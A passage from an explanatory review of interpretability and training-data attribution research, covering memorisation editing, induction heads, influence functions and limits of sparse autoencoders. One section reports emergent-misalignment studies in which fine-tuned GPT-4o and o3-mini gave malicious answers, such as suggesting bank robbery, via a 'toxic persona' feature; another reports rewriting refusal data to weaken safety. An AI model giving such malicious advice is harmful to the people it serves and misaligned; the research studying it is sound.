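| Factual questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

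The last row combines tests on training passages and famous quotations. Exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4% for the training passages and from 99.9% to 16.1% for the quotations. With a rival method, which learned from a list of passages to forget, the model still recited 60% of the quotations. However, the edited model was somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

An experiment with images provides a clearer check, because the researchers gave 10% of the training images random labels and so knew what the network had memorised. After the edit, the network repeated the wrong label for 3.5% of those images, down from 81.6%, and gave the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Its accuracy on new images also improved.

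The losses in the language model are harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The original model may have memorised sums, or it may calculate with precise mechanisms that little other text uses. In either case, the directions involved would look flat on average. Merullo and colleagues leave the question open and cite work on both sides, including evidence that language models add using trigonometry and that they use a collection of narrow heuristics. Similarly, recall of common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, survived almost intact, while accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78%. The method therefore separates widely used directions from rarely used ones, which only roughly matches the division between reasoning and memorisation.

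### When induction heads form

Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, form during a short period early in training. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied in 2022, they formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens. Before then, the models' predictions reflected how common each token was, and an earlier occurrence of the same pattern did not improve them. As these heads formed, the models became much better at using earlier text, and the training loss showed a small bump.

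To test whether the heads cause models to use earlier text, rather than just forming at the same time as that ability, Olsson and colleagues changed how the heads form. The heads normally depend on an earlier layer for information about the previous token, so the researchers changed the attention computation to include that information in each key. One-layer models then learned to use earlier text, which they otherwise never do, and deeper models learned it sooner. Ablating heads in a finished model could not have shown this, because ablation only tests what the model depends on at that point.

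In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) found that removing the training examples that most encourage induction heads made the heads form later in small Pythia models, while repeating those examples made them form sooner. In-context learning rose and fell with the heads. The heads eventually reached about the same strength with or without these changes.

The transition may be less abrupt inside the network than it appears from outside. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments in which many heads developed induction gradually, and their combined effect produced the sudden improvement. Some induction heads later turn into function-vector heads.

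Whether a model learns from context depends on its training data. In 2022, Chan and colleagues trained transformers on invented sequences and found that in-context learning required many rare items and bursts, in which an item appears several times close together, as a surname does in a news story. With uniform data, the models stored the answers in their weights instead. The two properties plausibly matter because rare items are hard to memorise and bursts reward a model for using earlier items in the sequence. When a few items were very common and many were rare, as with words, models could learn in both ways. In-context learning was sometimes temporary in these experiments, disappearing later in training while the loss was still falling.

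### Features across checkpoints

To follow features through training, researchers compare checkpoints, copies of the model saved along the way. They can't simply apply one sparse autoencoder to all of them, because a concept's direction may change between checkpoints. Studies differ mainly in how they match features from one checkpoint to another.

Barez and colleagues find a broadly consistent order in the results, with features for particular tokens and other surface patterns forming before features for abstract or multilingual concepts. A feature often starts out noisy and then takes on a stable meaning, while its direction keeps drifting for some time. This fits the order in which models acquire abilities. They learn to predict common words and short phrases before longer text, and they learn grammar faster than facts.

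As in grokking, a mechanism can form before the ability it supports. The attention circuits for recalling facts appear while factual accuracy is still on a plateau. In models that fill in missing words, attention heads that follow grammatical relations appear before scores on a grammar test improve, and suppressing these heads delays the improvement. The second result is stronger evidence because it involves an intervention. However, researchers found almost all the known early signs by looking back through checkpoints after they knew the outcome.

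The components that carry out an algorithm can change during training while the algorithm stays the same. A circuit verified at one checkpoint may therefore describe the model poorly later in training.

### Fine-tuning and persona features

Fine-tuning (further training on a smaller dataset) starts from a model that already has many features, and can change its behaviour by strengthening some of them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws, and it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment.

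*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., OpenAI, 2025) found the same effect with bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad advice about cars, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on good advice did not have this effect.

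To find out what had changed, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, trained on the model's activations for pretraining text. They ran 44 prompts through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and selected the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each feature and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misaligned behaviour. The strongest was a "toxic persona" feature.

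Researchers tested the effects of adding and subtracting this feature, limiting the strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, so the feature could already cause this behaviour before fine-tuning. Subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the behaviour, which is better evidence that fine-tuning had caused the misalignment through this feature.

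Reinforcement learning experiments support the same explanation. Rewarding o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers also made it broadly misaligned. A reward is a single number and contains much less information than a written answer, so it could more plausibly strengthen an existing persona than create one. The models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy" persona. The misalignment caused by insecure code was also easy to reverse with just 200 harmless examples.

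Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful advice made 17–35% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 0.4% after good advice. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with a single feature raised the rate to 62%. To check whether steering with almost any feature might do this, they steered with random features that had also become more active. These produced misaligned answers at most 0.2% of the time on average, compared with 2–5% for features chosen by their meaning.

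However, most of the chosen features had no such effect, and the increase in a feature's activity did not predict the effect of steering with it. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 also did not consistently suppress it in the fine-tuned versions. So a feature that can cause bad behaviour is not always the one that fine-tuning has strengthened to produce it.

Vetter and colleagues also looked for the kind of text that might have produced these features. Among a million web documents, those that activated the features most were often stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from their content did, even in models other than the one whose features had selected the documents. Wang and colleagues also had difficulty making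 models misaligned with human-written data. The format or phrasing of the examples must therefore matter as well as their subject. The developers have not disclosed the models' pretraining data, and the web documents were only a stand-in for it, so the origin of the features remains uncertain.

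## Tracing a behaviour to training examples

Vetter and colleagues found that stories about villains activate persona features, but a text can activate a feature without having helped to create it. The direct test is to retrain the model without that text, but testing a billion examples this way would take a billion training runs. Influence functions estimate the result of retraining without an example, using only a single trained model. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied them to neural networks in 2017.

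### Leaving out one example

Suppose training has found the weights $\theta^*$ with the lowest average loss over $n$ examples. Now give one example $z$ some extra weight $\varepsilon$:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n L(z_i, \theta) + \varepsilon \, L(z, \theta) \right]$$

With $\varepsilon = 0$ this is ordinary training, and $\varepsilon = -1/n$ cancels the contribution of $z$. The gradient of the expression in brackets is zero at its minimum, whatever the value of $\varepsilon$. Differentiating that condition at $\varepsilon = 0$ shows how the minimum moves:

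$$H \, \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1} \nabla L(z)$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes its curvature. Setting $\varepsilon$ to $-1/n$ gives the predicted change in the weights. Multiplying that by the gradient of the loss on a query $q$, such as the Dallas prompt with its answer, gives the predicted change in that loss:

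$$L_{\text{without } z}(q) - L(q) \approx \frac{1}{n} \, \nabla L(q)^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive value means that the model would predict $q$ less well without $z$, so $z$ supported the output.

For example, suppose a model estimates a single weight $\theta$ from 1, 2 and 6, with the squared loss $(\theta - z)^2$. The best estimate is the mean, 3. At that point the gradient for the 6 is $2(3 - 6) = -6$, and $H$ is 2. The formula predicts that dropping the 6 changes the estimate by ⅓ × ½ × (−6) = −1, which gives 2. Retraining on 1 and 2 gives 1.5.

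The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of the loss over all three examples. Dropping the 6 lowers the curvature from 2 to 4/3, so the estimate moves further than predicted. Using 4/3 in the formula gives the correct change of −1.5. The error almost disappears when only one number in a million is dropped, but it returns in full when a third of them are. Many practical uses of influence functions involve removing a large group of examples at once.

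The formula has other sources of error in neural networks. The curvature of the loss changes as the weights move, training usually stops before reaching a minimum, and $H$ has no inverse in directions where the loss is flat. Researchers usually make $H$ invertible by adding a small constant to the curvature, but Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that such fixes change what the formula estimates. The true effect of leaving out one example also depends heavily on the training run's random seed.

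### Approximating the curvature

A model with 100 million weights has a Hessian with 10 quadrillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that approximate the Hessian. All three first use random projections to compress each example's gradient to 4,096 numbers per weight matrix. They also scale every gradient to the same length so that a few very large ones don't dominate the scores.

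Gradient similarity, or GradSim, ignores curvature by replacing $H$ with the identity matrix. An example scores highly if its gradient points the same way as the query's, meaning that both would change the weights in the same direction. With the three numbers above, this would halve the curvature and give an estimate of 1. Ignoring curvature doesn't change the ranking of the examples when there is only one weight, but it can in a network with many weights, because the curvature differs between directions.

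TrackStar estimates the curvature from the gradients. It gives less weight to directions that are common among the gradients of the training examples and queries. For example, if every query has the form "X is the capital of Y", this reduces the effect of the shared wording.

K-FAC models the curvature of each weight matrix with two much smaller matrices, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs, and assumes that the inputs and gradients are independent. For a layer with 1,024 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full curvature matrix has about 18 trillion entries, while the two factors together have about 18 million. Merullo and colleagues used the same kind of factors to look for memorised passages. EK-FAC, a refinement, corrects the estimated curvature in each direction, but Sindlinger and colleagues found that it hardly changed the rankings.

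Another family of methods follows the effect of one example through all the later training steps, which avoids assuming that training has reached a minimum. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, checked such estimates by leaving an example out of a single update and rerunning the rest of the training. They found that existing formulas assume plain gradient descent, whereas developers mostly use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight using a record of earlier gradients. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and true effects, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

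| Model and learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, highest rate tested | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, lowest rate tested | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, highest rate tested | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, lowest rate tested | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Most of the remaining error comes from treating the effect of each training step as linear. This error grows with the size of the steps and the number of steps after the example. That is a problem for attribution to pretraining data, since hundreds of thousands of steps may follow an early example. Deng and colleagues tested only fine-tuning and short training runs.

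### What influential text contains

Grosse and colleagues first applied influence functions to large language models in 2023, using EK-FAC. According to Sindlinger and colleagues' summary, much of the influential text resembled the query on the surface, but the similarities were more abstract in larger models. Influence estimates also correctly implied that a model trained on "A is B" does not learn "B is A", much as ROME's edits work in only one direction.

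Ruis and colleagues later used EK-FAC on models with 7 and 35 billion weights and found that the influential documents differed between reasoning and factual recall. For questions that required reasoning, these documents often showed a procedure for solving that type of problem, such as a formula or code, rather than the answer. For factual questions, a document supporting the fact was among the 500 most influential in only 30–55% of cases.

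Chang and colleagues found in 2025 that BM25, a simple keyword search, was better than their own method, TrackStar, at retrieving text that states a given fact. BM25 ranks texts by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

That result is less damaging than it sounds, because a model need not have learned a fact from text that states it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that many of the influential examples in Chang and colleagues' study supported the answer without stating the fact, by making the right kind of answer, or the right name, more likely.

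It is better to ask which texts change the model's output. In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) took one training step on the ten passages each method ranked highest and measured how much the probability of a generated sentence changed. In a small model trained on Wikipedia text, the average change was 57% for BM25, 8.9% for TrackStar and 8.8% for random passages. However, they left out TrackStar's correction for the queries.

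Their own method reached 78%. It briefly trains the model on the generated sentence, once to make the sentence more likely and once to make it less likely, then looks for the training passages whose loss differs most between the two versions. They also retrained a second model without the top-ranked passages. Removing the passages their method had chosen raised the loss most, but they tested this on only four sentences.

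Which training examples count as influential depends heavily on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on seven fine-tuned models. Methods based on gradients, internal activations, text embeddings and shared words agreed little with one another, and the level of agreement varied by task.

### Removing a property and retraining

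None of these studies establishes which training text the model needed. Sindlinger and colleagues tried to do so in November 2026 by controlling the training data:

1. They chose a property, such as reflexive pronouns, and removed every sentence their filter found to have it.
2. They trained one GPT-2-style model on the full data and another, from the same starting weights, on the filtered data.
3. They kept the test items that only the first model got right, since the removed sentences had presumably taught it those.
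4. They ranked a sample of at least five million training sentences by influence on those items, and counted how many of the top ten had the property.

To rank the sentences, they subtracted each one's influence on the wrong version of the item from its influence on the right one. This should cancel the effect of everything the two versions share.

They tested four points of grammar on models trained with 68 million, 130 million, 1.3 billion and 5.6 billion tokens. The table gives the results for the largest. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

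| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, filtered data | Top ten with the property: GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| "I'm not playing anymore", not "I'm playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| "Which girls ran?", not "Which ran girls?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
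| "The boy hurt himself", not "The boy hurt herself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |

K-FAC was the best influence method for all four. Training on more data made little difference to how often the methods found the right sentences, except for reflexives, where they did better in models trained on less data.

BM25 scored 100% for reflexives, but this was nearly guaranteed because the two versions of an item differ only in a word such as "himself", and the filter had also searched for such words. BM25 matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the other two properties.

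Many of the influential sentences without the property were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model predict "the boy hurt himself". The filters also made mistakes. In a check of 100 sentences, the filter for questions caught only 62% of the real cases, and only 62% of the sentences it selected were real cases, so the table's result for questions is uncertain. For reflexives and words like "anymore", the ranking worked much worse without a wrong version to compare against, and someone investigating a real output may not have one.

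The researchers ran the same test on facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. They removed sentences that mention both names, and sentences that mention only one, unless that name was too common. At best, 35% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and 26% for another trained on Wikipedia. TrackStar did best, with K-FAC close behind.

With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top ten sentences contained only one of the two names. Such sentences could make "Paris" a more likely answer to any question about a capital, without linking it to France. Fragments without a verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", made up 22% of the top-ten results, and most of them mentioned one of the right names. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments' high ranking to scaling every gradient to the same length, which gives a single name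 in a very short text a lot of weight.

The low scores for facts may partly reflect the test. Filtering lowered accuracy on the Wikipedia facts only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The full model got 261 facts right that the filtered model got wrong, but the filtered model got 158 right that the full model got wrong. The researchers suggest that filtering had removed competing answers, such as "Warsaw" in a question about the Czech capital. The two models also saw their data in different orders, and each was trained only once. Some of the 261 differences may therefore be unrelated to the removed sentences, in which case no attribution method could trace them to those sentences.

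### Attribution to heads and concepts

The query doesn't have to be an output. In the influence formula, any quantity $f$ that changes smoothly with the weights can replace the loss on the query:

$$I_f(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1} \, \nabla L(z)$$

A positive score now means that giving $z$ more weight would increase $f$.

Chen and colleagues introduced Mechanistic Data Attribution in January 2026. In this method, $f$ measures how well one attention head performs its function, and the gradients and curvature cover only that head's weights. They used it to find that removing certain training examples delays the formation of induction heads. In Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights, they removed or repeated at most 10% of the examples from the period when the heads form. Removing or repeating the same number of random examples had little effect.

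The most influential examples were highly repetitive, including XML and LaTeX markup, database rows, and a meaningless string that repeats "Aczg". This makes sense, because copying from earlier in the text predicts such text very well. Examples chosen for one induction head also affected the others, so they seem to strengthen the copying mechanism in general rather than a particular head.

However, no small set of examples is responsible for the heads. The top 10% accounted for up to half of the total influence, but the heads still grew stronger when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples during this period. Almost any text seems to contribute a little, and repetitive text contributes more.

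They also had a language model describe the patterns in the influential text and write programs to generate more of it. Adding this synthetic text raised the induction scores of four models by 10–16%. Patterns found with the 14-million-weight model helped the 160-million-weight model more than patterns found with that model itself. For OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion weights, they inspected the influential text but did not retrain the models.

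Chen and colleagues also take the parallel changes in a model's in-context learning as causal evidence that this ability depends on induction heads. But a model might learn several ways of using context from repetitive text, and the experiment can't separate their effects. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such confounders remain possible.

Concept influence instead sets $f$ to the strength of a feature, $v \cdot x$, where $x$ is an activation vector and $v$ may come from a probe or a sparse autoencoder. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues developed it in *Concept Influence* (February 2026) because a single output contains much besides the behaviour of interest. In one test, a model gave violent advice about revenge that also mentioned identity checks and privacy law. Ordinary influence functions traced this answer to text about legal terms and tax relief. Concept influence, using a direction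 for "evil", traced it to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

They then tested the rankings by retraining Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets. Half of each dataset was harmless, and the other half contained bad examples such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Removing the highest-ranked examples substantially reduced the model's "evil" score, and concept influence worked best on all four datasets. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could make the model worse than training on all of them.

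A faster method skips gradients and scores each example by how strongly it activates the feature. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with 1,170 seconds for concept influence. It sometimes failed completely when the training data had little in common with the behaviour, as with mistakes in maths problems, but it did best on a real set of conversations. A model trained on 5% of that data, chosen this way, followed conversations as well as one trained on all of it, and its "evil" score was 0.8 out of 100 instead of 2.3.

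### Deleting and rewriting examples

Kowal and colleagues' mixed datasets are an easy case because half the examples were bad ones that the researchers had added. With ordinary data, deletion has had weaker effects. Matlin and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Coalson and colleagues, who traced toxic language in a small Pythia model to its pretraining documents. Deleting the most influential 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most. Deleting half reduced it by 33%, but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

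Deleting whole documents was part of the problem, since some scored highly because of common function words or one odd token in a harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues penalised only small clusters of influential tokens during training, toxicity fell to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level in models with up to a billion weights.

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, filtering human preference data by influence raised a reward model's accuracy by only 1.5%.

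Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, asked whether the fault lies with the choice of examples or with what researchers do to them. They fine-tuned four open models and looked for the training examples that most affected whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. Deleting these examples, which made up 2.5% of the data, or doubling their weight had inconsistent effects, sometimes the opposite of what was predicted. Rewriting their responses while keeping the questions had large effects in both directions, larger than rewriting random examples did.

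They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo2-7B. The table gives safety scores on two benchmarks, where higher is safer. The influential examples are those that, according to the formula, should support refusal.

| Change to the selected examples | HarmBench, influential | HarmBench, random | WildJailbreak, influential | WildJailbreak, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.841 | 0.841 | 0.792 | 0.792 |
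| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.806 | 0.784 | 0.763 |
| Given double weight | 0.816 | 0.853 | 0.779 | 0.793 |
| Rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.844 | 0.880 | 0.795 |
| Rewritten to encourage compliance | 0.416 | 0.631 | 0.334 | 0.346 |

The formula fails the test closest to its definition. Deleting the influential examples should have lowered safety more than deleting random ones, but it lowered safety less. Doubling their weight should have raised safety, but lowered it slightly. One possible reason is that many other examples produce the same behaviour, so changing the weight of a few makes little difference.

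Rewriting works much better as a way to change a model, but its success doesn't validate the formula, because a rewritten response has a different gradient from the one the formula used. It shows that influence scores can identify good examples to rewrite, not that the original responses caused the behaviour. The advantage of choosing influential examples also varied. On WildJailbreak, responses that encouraged compliance did nearly as much damage when the researchers put them in random examples. Rewriting influential examples as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests, and its score on a benchmark of such requests fell from 0.516 to 0.252.

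## How much of the computation has been explained

Researchers can explain how GPT-2 small chooses between two names and how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out that Austin is the capital of the state containing Dallas, but they published these cases partly because their methods worked on them. Estimates of how much of a whole language model they understand range from about 90% to less than 0.01%, largely because researchers measure different things.

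| What researchers count | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a plausible label | Qwen3-32B | about 90% have one main function |
| Share of an activation reconstructed | GPT-4, one layer | about 76% of the variance |
| Performance after the reconstruction replaces the activation | GPT-4, one layer | that of a model trained with 10% of the compute |
| Prompts with a satisfying causal account | Claude 3.5 Haiku | about a quarter |

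### Labels and reconstruction

The first figure is Cammarata's rough estimate for neurons, which counts each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. A label describes when a neuron is active, but a prediction depends on many neurons at once. For example, Shilov and colleagues linked six neurons to the choice of a word after "an". Accurate labels for those neurons would not have shown that the six work as a group.

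The second measure is the share of the variance in a model's activations that an SAE can rebuild:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

Here $x$ is an activation vector, $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction and $\bar{x}$ the average activation. For SAEs trained on GPT-4 in 2024, the share left unexplained followed the curve

$$1 - R^2 \approx 0.09 + 0.056\, C^{-0.084}$$

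where $C$ is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's own training compute. At a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, this gives 24%. If the curve continued to hold, an SAE that took as much compute as GPT-4 itself would still miss 15%, and no amount of compute would bring the figure below 9%.

Variance is also a poor guide to which directions affect the model's output. Suppose the activations vary along only two directions. The first has a standard deviation of 10, but no later layer uses it, while the second has a standard deviation of 1 and determines the answer. An SAE that captures only the first direction explains 99% of the variance (100/101) but misses the information that determines the answer.

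*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026), a research log, describes a related problem in the middle layers of models of different sizes. If the variance of the activations rises from 50 to 200 while the SAE's error stays at 10, $R^2$ rises from 80% to 95% even though the SAE is no better. In the log's experiments, $R^2$ rose with scale while the SAE preserved less of the model's behaviour. The log doesn't claim that this holds for every model or layer. It recommends judging SAEs mainly by their effect on the output.

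It isn't clear what the missing part of the activations contains. Google DeepMind's interpretability team notes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that larger SAEs capture concepts that smaller ones leave in the error, so some of the error consists of features the SAE hasn't learned. But *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* finds that larger SAEs have high error in mostly the same contexts as smaller ones. It divides the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder. The remainder seems to contain fewer unlearned features, so larger SAEs may never remove it, yet it causes a proportional share of the damage to the model's predictions.

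### Reconstruction error as lost compute

To measure that damage, researchers put the reconstruction into the model in place of the real activation, run the remaining layers and record the loss. Many papers then report the "loss recovered":

$$\frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

where $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after setting the whole activation vector to zero. Bushnaq argued in 2024 that this makes SAEs look much better than they are. In an example from the replies, the loss is 2 for the original model, 3 with the SAE and 13 with the activations zeroed, so the SAE recovers 10/11 of the loss, or 91%. But zeroing the activations practically destroys the model, and almost anything looks good by comparison. A rise of even 0.3 is roughly the difference between Pythia models with 2.8 billion and 410 million weights.

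Bushnaq suggested working out how much compute it would take to train an ordinary model with the same loss. Loss falls with training compute approximately as

$$L(C) = E + a \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{-b}$$

where $C_0$ is the original model's compute and $E$ is the loss that no amount of training removes. To take some illustrative numbers, let $E = 1.7$, $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.15$, which gives the original model a loss of 2. If the SAE raises the loss to 2.12, then

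$$\frac{C}{C_0} = \left(\frac{2.12 - 1.7}{0.3}\right)^{-1/0.15} \approx 0.11$$

The model now performs like one trained with 11% of the compute, although its loss recovered is 98.9%. This estimate depends heavily on the curve used to convert loss to compute. With $E = 1.8$ and $a = 0.2$, the same rise in loss corresponds to only 4% of the compute. Neel Nanda agreed with Bushnaq's argument but said the right curve is usually hard to find.

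Bushnaq guessed that most SAEs leave a model with 1–10% of its effective compute, or less. The best reported result was about 10%, for a GPT-4 SAE with 16 million features. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for SAEs* (2025) cites the same figure. Its method fine-tunes the model to work better with the SAE in place. This removes 30–55% of the loss the SAE adds, but the SAE then describes a slightly different model. All these figures are for one SAE at one layer. To follow a circuit through the network, researchers need SAEs at several layers, and the errors can accumulate.

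Neurons do better on this measure. When Tigges and colleagues kept only the most active neurons, loss rose by 2.9%, which on the first curve above would correspond to keeping about 31% of the compute. The comparison is inexact because they left some neurons untouched and the curve is not for their Qwen model. Keeping a neuron also doesn't explain what it does. As Bushnaq noted, using all the neurons gives perfect reconstruction. A low loss is informative only if the parts that produce it are understandable, and Leo Gao, who worked on the GPT-4 SAE, proposed measuring that separately.

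### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs go further than labels and reconstructions because they trace how features produce a particular output. Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their graphs gave them "satisfying insight" into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so the figure could be quite different for a random sample of what people ask Claude. Even in the successful cases, they thought they had found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

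Part of the unexplained computation is in the error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. Researchers use two scores to measure how much a graph depends on these nodes. Completeness is the share of input to the graph's nodes that comes from features or tokens rather than error nodes, weighted toward nodes that affect the output more. The replacement score is the share of influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. It is usually lower because a single error node anywhere on a path excludes that path. For example, if 83% of the input at each step comes from features, 57% of the influence along three-step paths avoids error nodes.

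*Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* evaluates simplified graphs that group the main features by how they respond to related prompts. On two prompts about capitals, these graphs scored an average of 0.83 for completeness and 0.53 for replacement. Nearly half of the influence is therefore missing from the graphs, even for the kind of question researchers use to demonstrate the method.

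Tests of a graph also have limits. When Lindsey and colleagues changed a group of features, they held every layer up to a chosen one at fixed values. Any direct effect before that layer is guaranteed to match the graph, so it can't count as confirmation. Effects in later layers can contradict the graph, and the researchers considered changes in the model's output the best evidence.

The graphs also can't explain why a head attended to "Dallas", because they hold the attention weights fixed. An attempt to explain attention in GPT-2, more recent than Anthropic's method of July 2025, comes from the blogger nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, who trains one transcoder to rebuild the queries in each layer and another to rebuild the keys. If the query at one token is a sum of features with strengths $a_i$ and directions $u_i$, and the key at another is a sum with strengths $b_j$ and directions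 $w_j$, the attention score (leaving out constant terms) is

$$\frac{q \cdot k}{8} = \frac{1}{8} \sum_{i,j} a_i\, b_j\, (u_i \cdot w_j)$$

where 8 is the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features, such as "looking for a place" and "is a place". Typically 10 to 20 features are active per token on each side, so a single score can have 100 to 400 terms. This makes attention explicable in principle, but adds a great deal to graphs that people already have to simplify by hand.

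### Less than 0.01%

Jacob Hilton gave by far the lowest estimate, less than 0.01%, in the October 2026 dispute over Cammarata's essay. *Media Monitor* does not define what the percentage counts, so the number is better read as an order-of-magnitude estimate than as a measurement.

Labeling 90% of a network's neurons can still leave much of its computation unexplained. Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 neurons in its MLP layers. A 100-character label for each would take up about 46 megabytes, while the model's weights take up 16 gigabytes. Even a full set of correct labels would therefore contain about 0.3% as much data as the weights, and would leave out the attention heads and the strengths of the connections.

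AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that the field's aim may be unachievable. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, and it seems unlikely that they can be condensed into the paragraph or so that a person can keep in mind.

A language model's large file size is a good argument against expecting a one-paragraph explanation of it, but file size is a poor measure of how hard something is to understand. In Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, a few trigonometric identities account for nearly all of what thousands of weights do. A phone book contains a lot of data that can't be compressed, but it is easy to understand. If most of a model's weights store separate facts, researchers could understand how it looks them up without reading every fact. The argument from file size is much stronger if the weights mostly contain millions of different,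 interacting heuristics.

### Where explanations are nearly complete

The most demanding standard so far is a mathematical proof. In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained small one-layer transformers to output the largest of several numbers, then used their understanding of the weights to prove a minimum accuracy. Running the model on every input also proves its accuracy and requires no understanding, but with four numbers and 64 possible values for each, it takes 64⁴ runs, or about 16.8 million. Someone who knows that the attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to can instead check these two properties in the weights, which takes far fewer steps. The length of the proof therefore measures how much the explanation has compressed the model.

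"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" tested 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, but tended to guarantee a lower accuracy. The main obstacle was noise in the weights. A proof must allow for the largest error that each small deviation from the ideal algorithm could cause, and over several steps these worst cases add up to far more error than the model actually makes.

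A small network can still be hard to explain. *AlgZoo*, a January 2026 post, is subtitled "uninterpreted models with fewer than 1,500 parameters".

Researchers can train networks that are easier to explain than ordinary ones. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described transformers trained on Python code with nearly all their weights fixed at zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore has only a few connections, which a person can follow. One such model closes a string with the right quotation mark in two steps. Near the input, one neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. In a later layer, an attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type.

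For a range of simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same loss. The researchers tested each circuit by ablating everything else in the model and, separately, by ablating only the circuit. But sparse models need roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same ability, and the researchers had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. The DeepMind team sees no sign that such methods will become efficient enough for leading models.

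A third approach takes an ordinary network and divides up its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, in a method from June 2025, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple components:

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

A second network estimates which components are needed for each input. Training then weakens the other components by random amounts while requiring the output to stay the same. Since the components add up to the original weights, no part of the computation is left in an error node, and the decomposition describes how the network uses its activations as well as what they encode. The 2025 experiments recovered the right components in toy models, such as one that stores five features in two dimensions. These models are far simpler than a language model, and the researchers already knew which components to expect.

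### Why two leading teams changed direction

The two best-known industrial teams moved most of their effort elsewhere, partly because progress towards complete explanations was slow. DeepMind's team announced its change in December 2025, saying it was disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering. It mentioned self-repair and persistent SAE errors. Most methods also struggled with long reasoning and multi-step action in large models, the behaviour that now matters most.

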